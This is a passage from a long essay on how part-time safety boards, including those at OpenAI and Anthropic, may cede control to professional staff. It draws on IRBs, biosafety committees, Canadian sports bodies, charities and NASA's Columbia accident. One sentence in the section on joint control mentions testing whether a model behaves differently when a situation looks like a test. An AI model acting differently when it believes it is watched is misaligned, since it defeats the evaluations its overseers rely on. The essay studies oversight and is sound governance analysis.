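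Refusal usually has a downside too, however. If the size of that downside is C, the threshold falls to (L − C)/(B + L). With the harm still at five times the benefit and the downside of refusal equal to the benefit, the board should approve whenever α is above 67%, so at 80% it goes back to approving unread. The threshold therefore depends on what the board counts as a downside. A delay that keeps a useful medical tool from patients should count, but lost profit should not count for OpenAI's committee, whose members may consider only the company's mission on safety questions.

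The board also has to estimate α, the share of staff proposals it would agree with, and it can't learn this without checking some of them. On the same evidence, a confident member could put α at 90% and a suspicious one at 70%. If refusing a proposal did no harm, and a bad proposal did five times as much harm as a good one did good, the two would vote differently.

Aghion and Tirole's footnote also contains a partial answer. A board that can't tell good projects from harmful ones can still refuse to approve anything until the staff prove that their proposal isn't harmful. This requires hard information, which is economists' term for information the board can easily verify once it has it. A test result that an outside laboratory can quickly reproduce might qualify, while a manager's assurance that the safeguards are strong would not. However, it is much easier to verify that a model failed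 a test than that it has no dangerous ability.

### The printers who kept their elections

The best-known challenge to Michels is *Union Democracy* (1956), a study of the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union, by the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman. The union was large and had full-time officers, so on Michels's account a small group should have held on to power. Instead, according to AcaWiki's summary of the book, it had two active political parties that competed in real elections.

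The researchers interviewed ordinary members, print shop chairmen and the leaders of both parties in New York. They sampled whole shops, which let them compare similar men in large and small workplaces. Lipset (1988) recalled that the main sample had only 434 men, yet showed large and consistent differences. Printers with similar backgrounds behaved differently depending on their shop. Lipset concluded that Michels's "iron law" of oligarchy "was not made of iron".

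An opposition party has a reason to find out what the officers are doing and tell the voters, and it has people ready to take over. Michels's party members, busy with their own jobs, had neither advantage. The printers also knew their trade, so their officers could not easily confuse them with technical language.

Lipset called the union the most democratic labour organisation in North America at the time, and it interested him because it was an exception. One exception disproves an iron law, but it doesn't disprove a tendency. Safety boards also have no equivalent of the union's second party. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have the full-time job of arguing to the board against the safety team's recommendations.

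### Can the board and the staff both gain?

One group can gain control without the other losing it. Means described cases of "joint control", in which managers and a strong group of stockholders each had to take account of the other, and he suspected that they were more common than his figures showed. A larger safety team can also give a board new choices by running tests that a smaller team couldn't, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test.

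In Aghion and Tirole's model, the board and staff can both gain influence. Suppose the staff improve from an e of 0.2 to 0.9, while the board studies as hard as before, with E at 0.84. The staff now decide 14% of the time instead of 3%, and the board gets the project it would have chosen 96% of the time instead of 87%, although the staff might not stay so active under such close supervision. But continuing to study this hard gives the board a payoff of 0.60, compared with 0.76 if it relied on the staff, so members who are free to choose would cut back.

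## What happened when research ethics boards hired professional staff?

In the United States, a university researcher who wants to test a drug on patients must first get approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee made up mostly of other researchers. Until the late 1990s, unpaid professors usually ran these boards with the help of one clerk. Professors still hold most of the seats and vote on the riskiest studies, but most decisions are now made outside board meetings, many of them by full-time administrators. This is the best-documented case of staff taking control from volunteers, and the staff didn't have to fight for it.

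### What an IRB decides

Congress required these boards in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed Black men with syphilis for decades and never offered them penicillin. An institutional review board (IRB) checks whether a study keeps the risks to its subjects low, tells them enough to consent, and chooses them fairly. It can approve the study, require changes, or reject it.

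The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes three routes a study can take in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). If the study carries more risk than daily life does, a majority of the board must meet to discuss it, including at least one member who isn't a scientist. In expedited review, one experienced member can approve some low-risk studies alone. Some studies, such as anonymous surveys, are exempt. Under federal guidance, someone other than the researcher who knows the regulations well should decide whether a study is exempt. That person doesn't have to be a board member.

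Whoever sorts the studies therefore decides how many the board sees. Anthropic's employees have a similar role when they judge whether a risk report relies heavily enough on marginal risk to need the trust's approval.

### From one clerk to a compliance office

Sociologist Sarah Babb's *Regulating Human Research* (2020) traces the change through more than 50 interviews. Babb had served on Boston College's IRB and noticed that its members relied on staff for anything to do with the regulations. Most of the people she interviewed were current or former IRB administrators, so her account probably reflects their view of the change more than the professors'.

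Babb calls the years up to the late 1990s the era of approximate compliance. Professors took the ethical questions seriously but often paid little attention to the exact requirements of the regulations. At a 1980 conference, two researchers from Tufts University said the board's chair had to keep up with the regulations and teach them to the other members. The clerk handled the paperwork. This arrangement worked less well as medical research became larger, more commercial and more complicated, and a series of research scandals ended it.

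After the scandals, federal regulators used their power to withhold millions of dollars in research money from universities. In *Outsourcing Ethics*, a review of Babb's book for the American Association of University Professors, the historian Zachary Schrag describes a "spree of enforcement actions" between 1998 and 2002. The regulators punished institutions without fully explaining what would satisfy them. Universities and hospitals responded with the strictest reading of the rules, which is why Babb calls the next period the era of hypercompliance.

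They also hired people whose whole job was to know the rules. By 2007, more than half of respondents to one survey said their IRB office had three or more full-time staff, and some offices were at least three times that size. A growing share of the staff had postgraduate degrees, and they reported to senior administrators instead of the professor who chaired the board. The survey came from PRIM&R, a nonprofit that trains and certifies IRB administrators, so it may have missed small colleges where a clerk still did the work.

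Hypercompliance soon held up medical research that universities wanted to do. From about the mid-2000s, IRB offices looked for faster and cheaper ways to satisfy the rules, such as standard forms and specialised software. Babb calls this the era of compliance with efficiency and argues that decisions moved permanently from professors to administrators during this period. Cost was one reason for the change. Another 2007 survey found that the median academic medical centre spent $781,224 a year on its IRB, and staff salaries made up the largest part.

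### The decisions that moved

| Decision | When professors ran the board | Where a professional office runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the study exempt? | Professors | Staff |
| What must the researcher change before the board sees it? | Professors | Staff |
| Should a low-risk study get expedited approval? | One experienced professor | Often a staff member who sits on the board |
| Should a riskier study go ahead? | The full board | The full board, on which some staff may vote |

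Babb's own research for the book followed the new pattern. Staff decided it was exempt, and she based her consent form on one of their templates. If the study had been riskier, professors would have discussed it, but only after she had consulted staff and revised it. Board members who see a study at that stage may never learn what was wrong with the first version, or what staff chose not to change.

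Federal regulations allow only board members to give expedited approvals, so institutions made their more experienced administrators board members. These administrators could then approve low-risk studies alone and vote on the riskiest ones. This gave staff some of the board's formal authority as well as practical control, and it required no change to the federal rules.

Professors kept their majority on the boards and still settled the hard ethical questions, such as whether a small risk of serious injury is acceptable in a study that could save lives. Full-time administrators have no obvious advantage over professors on such questions, but they do in applying the regulations, which list eight standard elements of informed consent and two kinds of waiver, each with its own conditions. Babb remembers feeling anxious when she first saw these lists and hoping that someone better qualified would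 apply them.

Her reaction fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a board studies less as its staff come to know more. Universities hired more, and more skilled, IRB staff because regulators had begun to punish mistakes that part-time volunteers were likely to make.

### Why a small federal office had such a large effect

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) oversees IRBs that review research funded by the US health department. Babb found that it had 22 employees responsible for more than 10,000 boards. In April 2021, GAO counted about half as many boards: 2,303 American boards that had recently reviewed research under federal rules, another 1,130 that had not, and 1,701 abroad. The reason for the difference is unclear, but even by GAO's count there were more than 100 active American boards for each employee.

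OHRP inspected an average of seven boards a year between 2010 and 2021, so most boards could expect never to be inspected. Universities still worried about inspections because a bad one could endanger their research funding. Inspectors had no power to set ethical precedents, so they mainly checked procedure: whether the right members took part, considered the required criteria, and followed the board's own policies. To be safe, a university needed a complete file on every decision, and full-time administrators are much better at keeping such files than professors with classes to teach.

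Babb compares IRBs with the offices that handle equal-opportunity law and financial regulation. Courts enforce equal-opportunity law and tend to reward visible signs of good faith, while the inspectors who enforce the rules for IRBs and financial firms want detailed records. IRBs and financial firms bought compliance software and outsourced work, but equal-opportunity offices did not. Three fields are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that the push for efficiency came from inspections and not simply from having professional staff.

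The same could happen at AI developers. If a regulator penalised them for incomplete files on their releases, they would have a strong reason to move the safety board's work to people who keep good files.

### When the file becomes the aim

Goal displacement happens when people start to treat a means, such as a complete file, as the end it was meant to serve. Babb lists it among the unintended consequences of professional IRB offices. Schrag notes that administrators told Babb they felt a duty to keep their institutions out of unfavourable newspaper stories. Avoiding such stories protects the university's reputation, which is different from protecting the people in a study, and it could count against research on any controversial subject.

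Hypercompliance also brought much more social science under review, including unfunded and exempt studies, although the rules hadn't changed. In the 1990s Babb travelled to a semi-authoritarian country and quoted professionals by name on their government's policies. She is unsure whether a graduate student could get permission to do that today.

Professional staff also helped solve the problem. IRB administrators and others in research administration later campaigned for a more flexible reading of the rules, which gave some sociologists and anthropologists relief. Professors with one clerk would have struggled to organise a national campaign like that.

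### What the University of California measured

*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses. To compare the campuses' IRB offices fairly, it looked at 205 large late-stage trials that each ran at several sites. Offices with more applications per staff member took longer to approve a trial, and offices with more certified staff took less time. Neither factor had a significant effect on the time the committees themselves took. With only five campuses, though, other differences between them could explain the results.

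Three of the 15 committees took a median of 57 days to review a trial, compared with 28.5 days for the other 12. During the study, each campus's IRB director received monthly reports on the quality of the office's data, and the median time to approval fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 days in the third. Part of that fall may come from the study's design, which included only trials that a campus both received and approved during 2014. A trial that arrived in September could therefore appear in the data only if the board approved it within about four months.

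Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues (2018), in *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board*, followed one of the campuses, San Diego, for longer. New applications per staff member rose from 69 in 2013 to 72 in 2016. Over the same period, the median time staff took to review an application rose from 13 days to 25, and the median time to final approval from 75 days to 86. They attributed the delays to staffing, but a 4% increase in workload seems too small to nearly double the staff review time unless the office was already close to its limit. Withdrawals of applications rose from 9 in 2013 to 43 in 2014, largely because commercial sponsors' deadlines had passed.

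San Diego also used its figures to change what the volunteers did. One committee took a median of 53 days to review late-stage commercial trials, significantly longer than the others. It had been examining the science of trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already reviewed and the university couldn't alter. The chairs of the slowest committees received extra training and figures on their committees' performance, and afterwards that committee took no longer than the rest.

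This may have been a sensible way to avoid duplicated work, but under federal regulations, an IRB is also expected to make sure a trial has enough scientific merit to justify its risks. *Flying Blind*, a 2024 paper, cites interviews in which IRB members consistently said they did not assess merit systematically. Some ignored this duty, and others felt unqualified. A committee that did assess merit would look slow in a table of review times, and the table would not show the reason.

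Both California studies acknowledge the problem. Caligiuri and colleagues did not try to define the quality of a review, and Fontanesi and colleagues warned that the fastest approval isn't always the best.

### Why protection is seldom measured

An office's software automatically records the date of every application and approval. But Rosenfeld (2020), in *Managing What You Can't Measure*, points out that no system records how often research harms its subjects, and that even if one did, it would be hard to trace a particular injury to an IRB's decision. When a board prevents an injury, there is nothing to record. People also disagree about whether the purpose of review is to prevent harm or to make sure that the knowledge gained justifies the risk.

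Researchers have mostly measured things other than the quality of IRB decisions. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) found 16 studies that discussed the quality or effectiveness of these decisions, but none gave an explicit, measurable definition. One used substitutes such as whether a board had written policies, who its members were and what it cost, though a board could do well on all of these and still approve a dangerous study.

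The health department's inspector general asked for ways to evaluate IRBs in 1998, but 25 years later GAO found that neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed how well the boards protected people. GAO suggested several methods, including surveys of research subjects and mock applications. It had tried a mock application in 2009, when it sent three commercial boards a plan to test a fictitious medical device, and one board approved it. Such an application directly tests whether a board notices a bad proposal, but three boards are far too few to show how common the failure was.

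GAO followed up on its recommendations until December 2025. The health department had collected advice from an expert committee and held a public meeting on four ways to measure effectiveness, but had not adopted any. GAO closed the recommendation anyway, because the department had examined the options.

It is therefore unknown whether subjects became safer when staff took over. Babb thinks the present system works, because there seem to have been few biomedical scandals in recent decades. Schrag is less sure, and mentions the deaths of some research participants and a dirty, overcrowded testing centre whose IRB belonged to the spouse of one of the centre's executives. Neither argument separates the effect of professional staff from the effects of other changes in medical research. A safety board would have a similar problem, because months without a disaster could mean either that its reviews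 were good or that none of the models it approved was very dangerous.

### The move to commercial boards

Boards unconnected to any research institution have existed since 1968, long before universities hired professional IRB staff, but they now review a much larger share of research. GAO found that they reviewed 25% of clinical research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although they made up only 2% of American boards. Most of the growth went to WCG and Advarra, two companies owned by private equity firms. Together they handled about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or about 44% of all such research. FDA officials cautioned that the pandemic had held back university research in 2020 and 2021, which may have exaggerated the trend.

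Speed was a large part of commercial boards' appeal. In a small sample that GAO collected, two commercial boards took about three weeks from application to approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18. Commercial boards often meet every week and can afford to pay their members, while most members of a university's board are volunteers with other work to do. Federal policy also helped, because since 2020 most health department-funded research at multiple American sites has needed approval from a single board instead of one at each site, and commercial boards have more experience with this kind of review.

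In 2018 the largest commercial board charged $1,864 per study, plus $1,076 for each lead researcher and further fees for changes. A drug company that finds a board too strict can take its next study to another one. Several experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve studies, and to do so quickly, to please clients. When GAO's report came out, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) said that private equity ownership had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. Some of the companies that run the boards try to reduce the pressure by barring board members from owning shares in the company or by keeping sales staff out of board meetings.

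Commercial boards' staff can also be very good. Even administrators at other boards told GAO that private equity money had paid for training across the field. There is no evidence that commercial boards protect subjects better or worse than universities' boards, for the same reason that there is little evidence about how well boards protect subjects in general. AI developers that pay for outside reviews of their models create a similar conflict of interest. Anthropic's rule that the trust must approve its choice of reviewer is one way to reduce it.

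Inspections have lagged behind the shift of work to commercial boards. In a 2024 assessment, the FDA found that these boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. The agency now plans to inspect each commercial board at least once every five years. OHRP told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its own improvements.

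### Biosafety committees

Institutional biosafety committees have begun to change in a similar way. They check whether genetically modified material used in research could infect laboratory workers or escape. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, requires them at institutions it supports. Eisenman, Debold and Riddle reported in *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research* (2021) that outside companies ran 35% of registered committees in 2019 and 60% in 2021. All three worked for Advarra, which sells this service, but their figures came from NIH.

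Gene therapy trials had grown and spread from large medical centres to small clinics, which had no committee and hired a company to run one, so the rise doesn't mean that universities were closing their own committees. If the number of locally run committees had stayed the same, the number of outside ones would have had to grow about 2.8 times to produce this change. Each registration counts once, whether the committee oversees a single trial at a clinic or hundreds of laboratories at a university, so the share of research that outside companies review may be well below 60%.

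There seems to be no comparable figure for any year since 2021, but the pressure has continued. In February 2026, Advarra's staff told NIH that more gene therapy trials were taking place in small and sometimes rural places without biosafety expertise (NIH, 2026).

On August 19, 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed letting one member of a biosafety committee, or a small group of members, approve several kinds of lower-risk research for the whole committee. The current rules forbid this, according to a table from NIH (2026). Under the proposal, the committee could also leave its periodic checks of approved research to staff. At institutions with the most dangerous laboratories, the biological safety officer must be a voting member of the committee, so the officer could presumably approve lower-risk studies alone. IRB administrators gained control of expedited approvals in the same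 way. One of NIH's stated aims is to make biosafety committees more consistent with IRBs.

As safeguards, the draft would also require a member who approves a study alone to notify the committee at once, and the approval would have to appear in full in the minutes of the committee's next meeting. Institutions would have to disclose whether an outside company runs their committee. Institutions have had to publish meeting minutes since June 2025, when NIH also began publishing the members' names, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

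Commercial committees might lose some work under the draft policy. A biosafety committee currently must approve every trial that puts engineered genetic material into people, but the draft mainly covers products that can spread, multiply or enter a patient's own DNA, or that are riskier to administer. Comments on the draft closed on October 19. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026) gave autumn 2026 as the target for the final policy, which would take effect six months after publication.

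### Why members kept more control in Britain

Edward Dove, who studied the committees that review research in Britain's National Health Service, reviewed Babb's book for Jotwell in 2020. Dove found her account of American boards convincing, but wrote that members of the British committees "still very clearly play the central role", even though their staff are crucial too. Dove had not studied how the British committees changed over time, but suspected that they had become somewhat more like the American boards.

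In Britain, a researcher who wants to start a clinical trial typically applies through a national system, which assigns the study to a committee that the government coordinates. Government offices also write detailed standards for the committees and revise them regularly. In the United States, each university has to work out for itself what vague federal rules require, and faces the consequences if it gets them wrong. Babb argues that organisations in countries with clearer rules and stronger regulators need fewer and less specialised compliance staff, who only have to follow the government's instructions. Committee members then have less reason to defer to staff.

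Canada offers a partial check on this explanation. Its research ethics boards are local, as in the United States, and in Dove's experience full-time staff largely run them. Dove thought the same might be true of Australia. If so, the cause is probably local responsibility for interpreting the rules rather than something peculiar to America. But the Canadian evidence is one person's experience, and the British and American findings may differ partly because Babb spoke mostly to administrators while Dove looked at the work of committee members.

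An American university can't create a national system by itself, but its professors can influence the office that now does most of the review work. Schrag's university set up a faculty board that helped choose the IRB manager and reviews the office's procedures as staff write or revise them. Reviewing procedures takes far less time than reading every application. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether the board has changed which studies the university approves.

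## Did volunteers lose control when sports bodies and charities hired professionals?

In the 1980s the Canadian government pressed its national sports bodies, which depended on its money, to hire professional staff. Most did, but volunteers kept the final say in most of them. American universities hired IRB staff under a similar threat to their funding, and most decisions passed to the staff. The Canadian record suggests that organisations can hire professionals without handing them full control, though it is less clear how much power the final say gave volunteers. Surveys of American charities cover far more organisations but contain little about who makes decisions.

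### Why the government wanted professional staff

A national sport organisation runs one sport across a country, from choosing the national team to organising championships. Volunteers traditionally governed these organisations in Canada. To help Canada win medals, the federal agency Sport Canada attached more conditions to its funding between 1984 and 1988, including four-year plans that matched the Olympic cycle. Wharam, Geringer and colleagues quote Trevor Slack and C. R. Hinings, two researchers who studied the programme, as saying that a professional bureaucracy seemed to be the structure "most conducive to the production of elite athletes", and that the way to build one was to hire more professionals.

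*The Organizational Structure and Effectiveness of Voluntary Organizations*, a study of 29 Canadian sports bodies, found that those with more salaried staff tended to be more effective, as did those that let people lower down decide on personnel and new programmes. But success may have led to the hiring, since winning teams attract money that can pay for staff.

### Three ways to run a sports body

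Slack, Hinings and Lisa Kikulis sorted the organisations into three types. *Design Archetype Utility for Understanding and Analyzing the Governance of Contemporary National* (Hoye, Parent and colleagues, 2020) reviews this research and describes the types roughly as follows.

| | Kitchen Table | Boardroom | Executive Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A few volunteers | The volunteer board | Professional staff, for many decisions |
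| Who does the work | Volunteers, chosen for interest and loyalty | Specialised volunteers and committees, with professional help | Professionals, with volunteer help |
| Rules and plans | Few | Formal roles and rules | Formal roles, rules and planning |
| Main funding | Members and fundraising | Public and private money | Government and companies |
| Test of success | Members like the service | Efficient administration | International wins |

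Sport Canada wanted sports bodies to become Executive Offices. Sport Law's *Form Follows Function*, a discussion paper for their boards and staff, places the three types on a continuum of change, but an organisation could stop at any point or turn back.

The same labels roughly fit the AI developers. OpenAI's written rules resemble a Boardroom, because a part-time committee has the right to approve safety decisions. Anthropic's scaling policy is closer to an Executive Office, because two employees decide whether most models can go ahead.

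### Who made the final decisions

In *Sector-Specific Patterns of Organizational Design Change* (1995), Kikulis, Slack and Hinings used the three types to track change in 36 organisations. They counted paid posts, volunteer roles and committees, and rated how many formal procedures each organisation had. To find out who was in control, they recorded where the final decision was made, how many levels of the organisation took part, and how far decisions were concentrated among volunteers.

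Hoye and colleagues report that, by these measures, two organisations were Kitchen Tables, 18 were Boardrooms and 12 were Executive Offices. The other four may have mixed features of several types, as some organisations did in a related study of 35 of these bodies in 1986. Volunteers still governed 20 of the 32 organisations that fitted a type, or about 63%, but the 12 Executive Offices are too many to treat as exceptions.

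The researchers also compared the organisations' structures in 1984, 1986 and 1988. The organisations generally moved away from the Kitchen Table structure, but Hoye and colleagues do not say how many moved, stopped halfway or went back. Most had kept a "volunteer-controlled and professionally supported" way of making decisions. Slack and Hinings had already found that, over the first two years, the organisations became more professional and more like one another, but that their decision-making did not change substantially.

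Hoye and colleagues list a shift from volunteer to professional decision-making among the main themes of the Canadian research, but the study they cite for this shift found that most organisations were still under volunteer control.

### What the volunteers kept, and why

The volunteers mostly kept strategic decisions and the final say, while employees supplied expertise and administration. Letting employees settle strategy threatens the people who govern a sport in a way that hiring an administrator or writing a job description doesn't. Kikulis and colleagues concluded that government by volunteers was these organisations' core value, which made decision-making especially hard to change. The organisations that became Executive Offices changed the most.

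Some sports bodies resisted quietly. *Toward an Understanding of the Role of Agency and Choice* describes "ceremonial conformity", in which an organisation adopts the form its funder wants but carries on much as before. Earlier researchers had assumed that the sports bodies simply gave in.

This may explain part of the contrast with IRBs, whose inspectors wanted the complete files that full-time staff keep best. A sports body could do much to satisfy Sport Canada by writing a four-year plan and hiring some employees, and its board didn't have to give up a vote to do either. IRBs also receive a stream of applications that somebody has to sort, whereas a sports body's board can probably settle its main questions in a few meetings a year. Staff may gain control most easily where decisions are small and numerous. At an AI developer, that would describe the daily choices about testing better than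 the release of a major model.

However, the Canadian measures mostly record formal authority. A volunteer board that approved every staff proposal in ten minutes, like the village library's committee, could still count as the final decision-maker. The measures don't show who drafted the options or how often the volunteers rejected them, so the figure of 20 out of 32 may overstate how many boards had real authority.

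### The record up to 1996

Slack and Hinings, with John Amis, later followed 36 organisations from 1984 to 1996 and examined six closely. According to Hoye and colleagues, the organisations that became Executive Offices had leaders with the skills to manage the change and volunteers who were willing to share power. In the others, leadership was ineffective, self-interest was common and volunteers held on to decisions.

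Six cases are too few to establish what caused the difference, and "failure" here means falling short of what the government wanted. A volunteer who wanted to keep control might have called the same outcome a success. The cases are still some evidence against Michels, who expected salaried officials to gain control even where members tried hard to keep it, because whether the volunteers agreed seems to have mattered a good deal.

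Across the whole group, changing everything quickly was not enough to transform an organisation and may have made transformation harder. The order of the changes mattered more, and organisations did better when they started with high-impact elements such as decision-making. If safety boards are similar, a change in who may approve a release is a better warning of lost control than a rise in staff numbers.

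### Research on sport since 2020

Nobody seems to have repeated the study of the 36 organisations. In 2020, Hoye and colleagues called for a new study with better measures of who makes decisions. They argued that professional staff and formal planning had become too common to distinguish one sports body from another. These organisations now also deal with media rights, sponsors, doping and sexual misconduct, and a Canadian law passed in 2009 requires more formal policies and more disclosure. This adds specialist work, so volunteers may well have less control now than in 1988, though this is a guess without new measurements.

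The best recent evidence on the staff themselves comes from grassroots sport. *Paid work in voluntary sport clubs* (2026) draws on interviews with club employees, who were paid but still understood their work mainly in terms of volunteering and club democracy. Because they saw themselves this way, their everyday improvising could make a club more professional. Control could plausibly drift to such employees without their seeking it, as they settle one small question after another to spare the volunteers trouble. But the interviews show only how employees saw their role, not who got their way when an employee and the committee disagreed.

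### What paid managers change in a charity

Hwang and Powell (2009), in *The Rationalization of Charity*, studied a random sample of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. They judged how far each had adopted professional management by its use of strategic planning, independent audits, quantitative programme evaluation and consultants. Charities with paid staff and full-time managers had adopted more of these practices, as had those whose leaders had management training. Having leaders from older professions such as medicine or law made no clear difference.

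These practices show how businesslike a charity is, not who controls it. An independent audit gives the board information that doesn't come from the charity's own staff. A strategic plan could help the board hold managers to their promises, or it could be a long document that managers wrote and the board approved.

A much larger national survey, Ostrower's *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (2007), had similar results. It covered 5,115 charities, 41% of those approached. Even after Ostrower allowed for size, funding and several other differences, charities with a paid chief executive were more likely to have an outside audit, to change auditors at least every five years, and to have written policies on conflicts of interest and on keeping documents. A paid chief executive made no significant difference to whether a charity had a separate audit committee or a policy to protect whistleblowers.

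Both studies have a selection problem. Charities that hire a chief executive differ from those that don't, and statistics can adjust only for measured differences. An ambitious board might both hire a professional and demand an audit, in which case the executive didn't cause the audit. Some Swiss sports federations also hired staff partly because of conflicts on their boards, so a weak board may be a cause of hiring professionals as well as a result.

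### How actively charity boards oversee

Ostrower also asked how active the boards were. Of the charities, 52% said their board was very active in overseeing finances, and the same share said so about setting policy. Only 32% said so about monitoring programmes and 17% about monitoring the board's own performance, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*. Monitoring programmes is the closest of these to a safety board's job, because it means checking what the staff do.

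*A Better Way to Deal With the Leadership Crisis*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that 54% of charities with a paid leader said their board very actively evaluated that leader. In nearly half of these charities, then, the board did not evaluate the leader very actively.

All of these figures come from the chief executives who answered Ostrower's questionnaire. She warns that people tend to give answers that flatter their organisation, so the true figures may be lower. An executive may also not know how much work board members do between meetings, or may think a board that asks few questions is a very good one.

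Ostrower reports in *Boards as an Accountability Mechanism* (2014) that the boards of larger charities tended to be more active in internal work such as financial oversight, but less active in dealing with the community. Larger charities usually have more employees, so this is some evidence against a simple link between more staff and less board oversight.

However, boards were less active when the chief executive was also a voting member. They did less to oversee finances, set policy and maintain community relations, and were not more active in any other area. Members may be reluctant to question a fellow board member, or passive boards may be more willing to give the executive a vote.

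Boards that recruited people for their willingness to give time were more active in almost everything, while those that looked for friends of existing members were less active in many areas. Board size made little difference to activity. In a follow-up study of medium-sized charities, boards were also more active where ordinary members could influence the agenda. On most boards the chair and the chief executive had a great deal of influence over the agenda, while other members had that much influence much less often. These findings fit the theory that whoever chooses the options can steer the decision, although keen members may instead ask for more say.

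A written policy on conflicts of interest was not a reliable sign of actual oversight. About a fifth of the charities had bought or rented something from a board member, or from a company connected to one, in the previous two years. Larger charities were more likely to have a written policy on such deals, but smaller ones were more likely to have had other board members review them.

### What a mistake costs

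Many volunteers at a sports body have probably played or coached the sport for years, so they can judge a proposal without much help from the staff. Few members of an AI safety board can judge a set of test results that way, which should make them rely on the staff more. But a sports body that hires the wrong coach loses some matches and can hire another, while a dangerous AI release may be impossible to undo. Fear of a disaster should make board members less willing to rely on the staff. The studies of sport and charity can't show which effect is larger.

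Directors may also have different motives from the volunteers. The Canadian volunteers had presumably joined largely to run their sport, and they defended that role against an agency that paid many of the bills. A director with a demanding job elsewhere may be relieved that the safety team has already settled a question.

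## What do aerospace and banking show about boards that oversee dangerous risks?

Space agencies, aircraft makers and banks can do great harm, and they employ many more safety or risk specialists than a charity or sports body does. They can still fail to prevent a disaster in three ways. The staff may not know about the danger, they may know but not tell the board, or the board may hear about it and do nothing. Hiring more specialists helps with the first problem but much less with the other two. All three appear in the records of NASA, Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank.

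### Columbia's silent safety staff

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who studied film of the launch asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says that the engineers then had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it.

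The engineers didn't know how bad the damage was because their managers had stopped them from finding out. They emailed their concerns to colleagues at two NASA centres, but the emails never reached the managers running the mission. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes even after it was shortened, but the managers spent only three minutes on the subject in their meeting. One slide mentioned only at the bottom that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the damage model.

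Investigators found that the NASA safety specialists in each of the main groups that discussed the foam were largely silent. This was partly because each programme bought safety services from the safety office at its NASA centre, so the specialists' jobs depended on the people they were checking. One division chief in Houston held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and ran a pre-launch review that partly assessed the chief's own work.

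The specialists also couldn't do their own detailed analysis, so in a meeting they could either accept the programme's figures or argue with people who almost always had more information. Although they were full-time professionals, they were in the position that part-time directors are usually in.

The shuttle program had more safety paperwork than most overseers could have handled. Its list of hazards included 4,222 that could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

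After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. The agency created the office but did not give its head that authority, and the programmes still provided most of the funding for safety staff elsewhere in the agency. Government auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but it had not changed by Columbia's final flight.

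The Columbia accident doesn't clearly show whether the position of safety staff matters more than their number, because the investigators also blamed years of job cuts. The manager of the whole shuttle programme had a safety staff of one. But the specialists who were present said little, and more people paid by the same source probably would not have said more.

### A technical authority with its own money

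The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself whether each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

This arrangement gives reserved powers to full-time specialists rather than part-time overseers. The power to define an anomaly may be the most important. Over 22 years, NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, which made them seem less urgent.

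The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took its idea partly from the US Navy, whose nuclear ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The head of the Navy's reactor programme serves for at least eight years, while Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms. The programme's leaders also ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, managers must examine the proposal critically themselves.

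Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. The launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, though differences between the rockets may explain some of that gap. The investigators had also picked organisations with good records, so their comparison can't show how often similar arrangements fail.

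NASA did set up technical authorities, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss before it retired in 2011. This is only weak evidence that the authorities made flights safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68%. NASA also began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, which may have improved safety more than the new reporting lines did.

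The later record is mixed. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule briefly lost full control while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA judged it too unsafe to carry them home and returned it empty, so this time doubts about a spacecraft did change the plan. But according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in February 2026 that the "most troubling" failures were in the agency's own leadership and decision-making, and that advocacy for the programme had gone beyond reasonable bounds.

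Isaacman also said that NASA had supervised Boeing so lightly that the agency didn't know enough to certify the capsule with confidence. The Columbia investigators had described much the same problem with a 1996 contract that handed shuttle operations to a private company. An independent authority can judge a spacecraft only if it has people of its own who understand how the spacecraft works.

### The panel that resigned

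NASA has had a part-time safety board, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, since 1968. Congress created it after a fire killed three Apollo 1 astronauts during a ground test. Most of its members are outside experts, and they can advise NASA but cannot block a launch.

In 1996 the panel reviewed the new shuttle contract and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, another team warned that the wish to cut costs was weakening the programme's ability to manage risk. The panel may have been right at the time, because the contract was just starting, but a panel that reviews a change at the start can't find problems that take years to develop.

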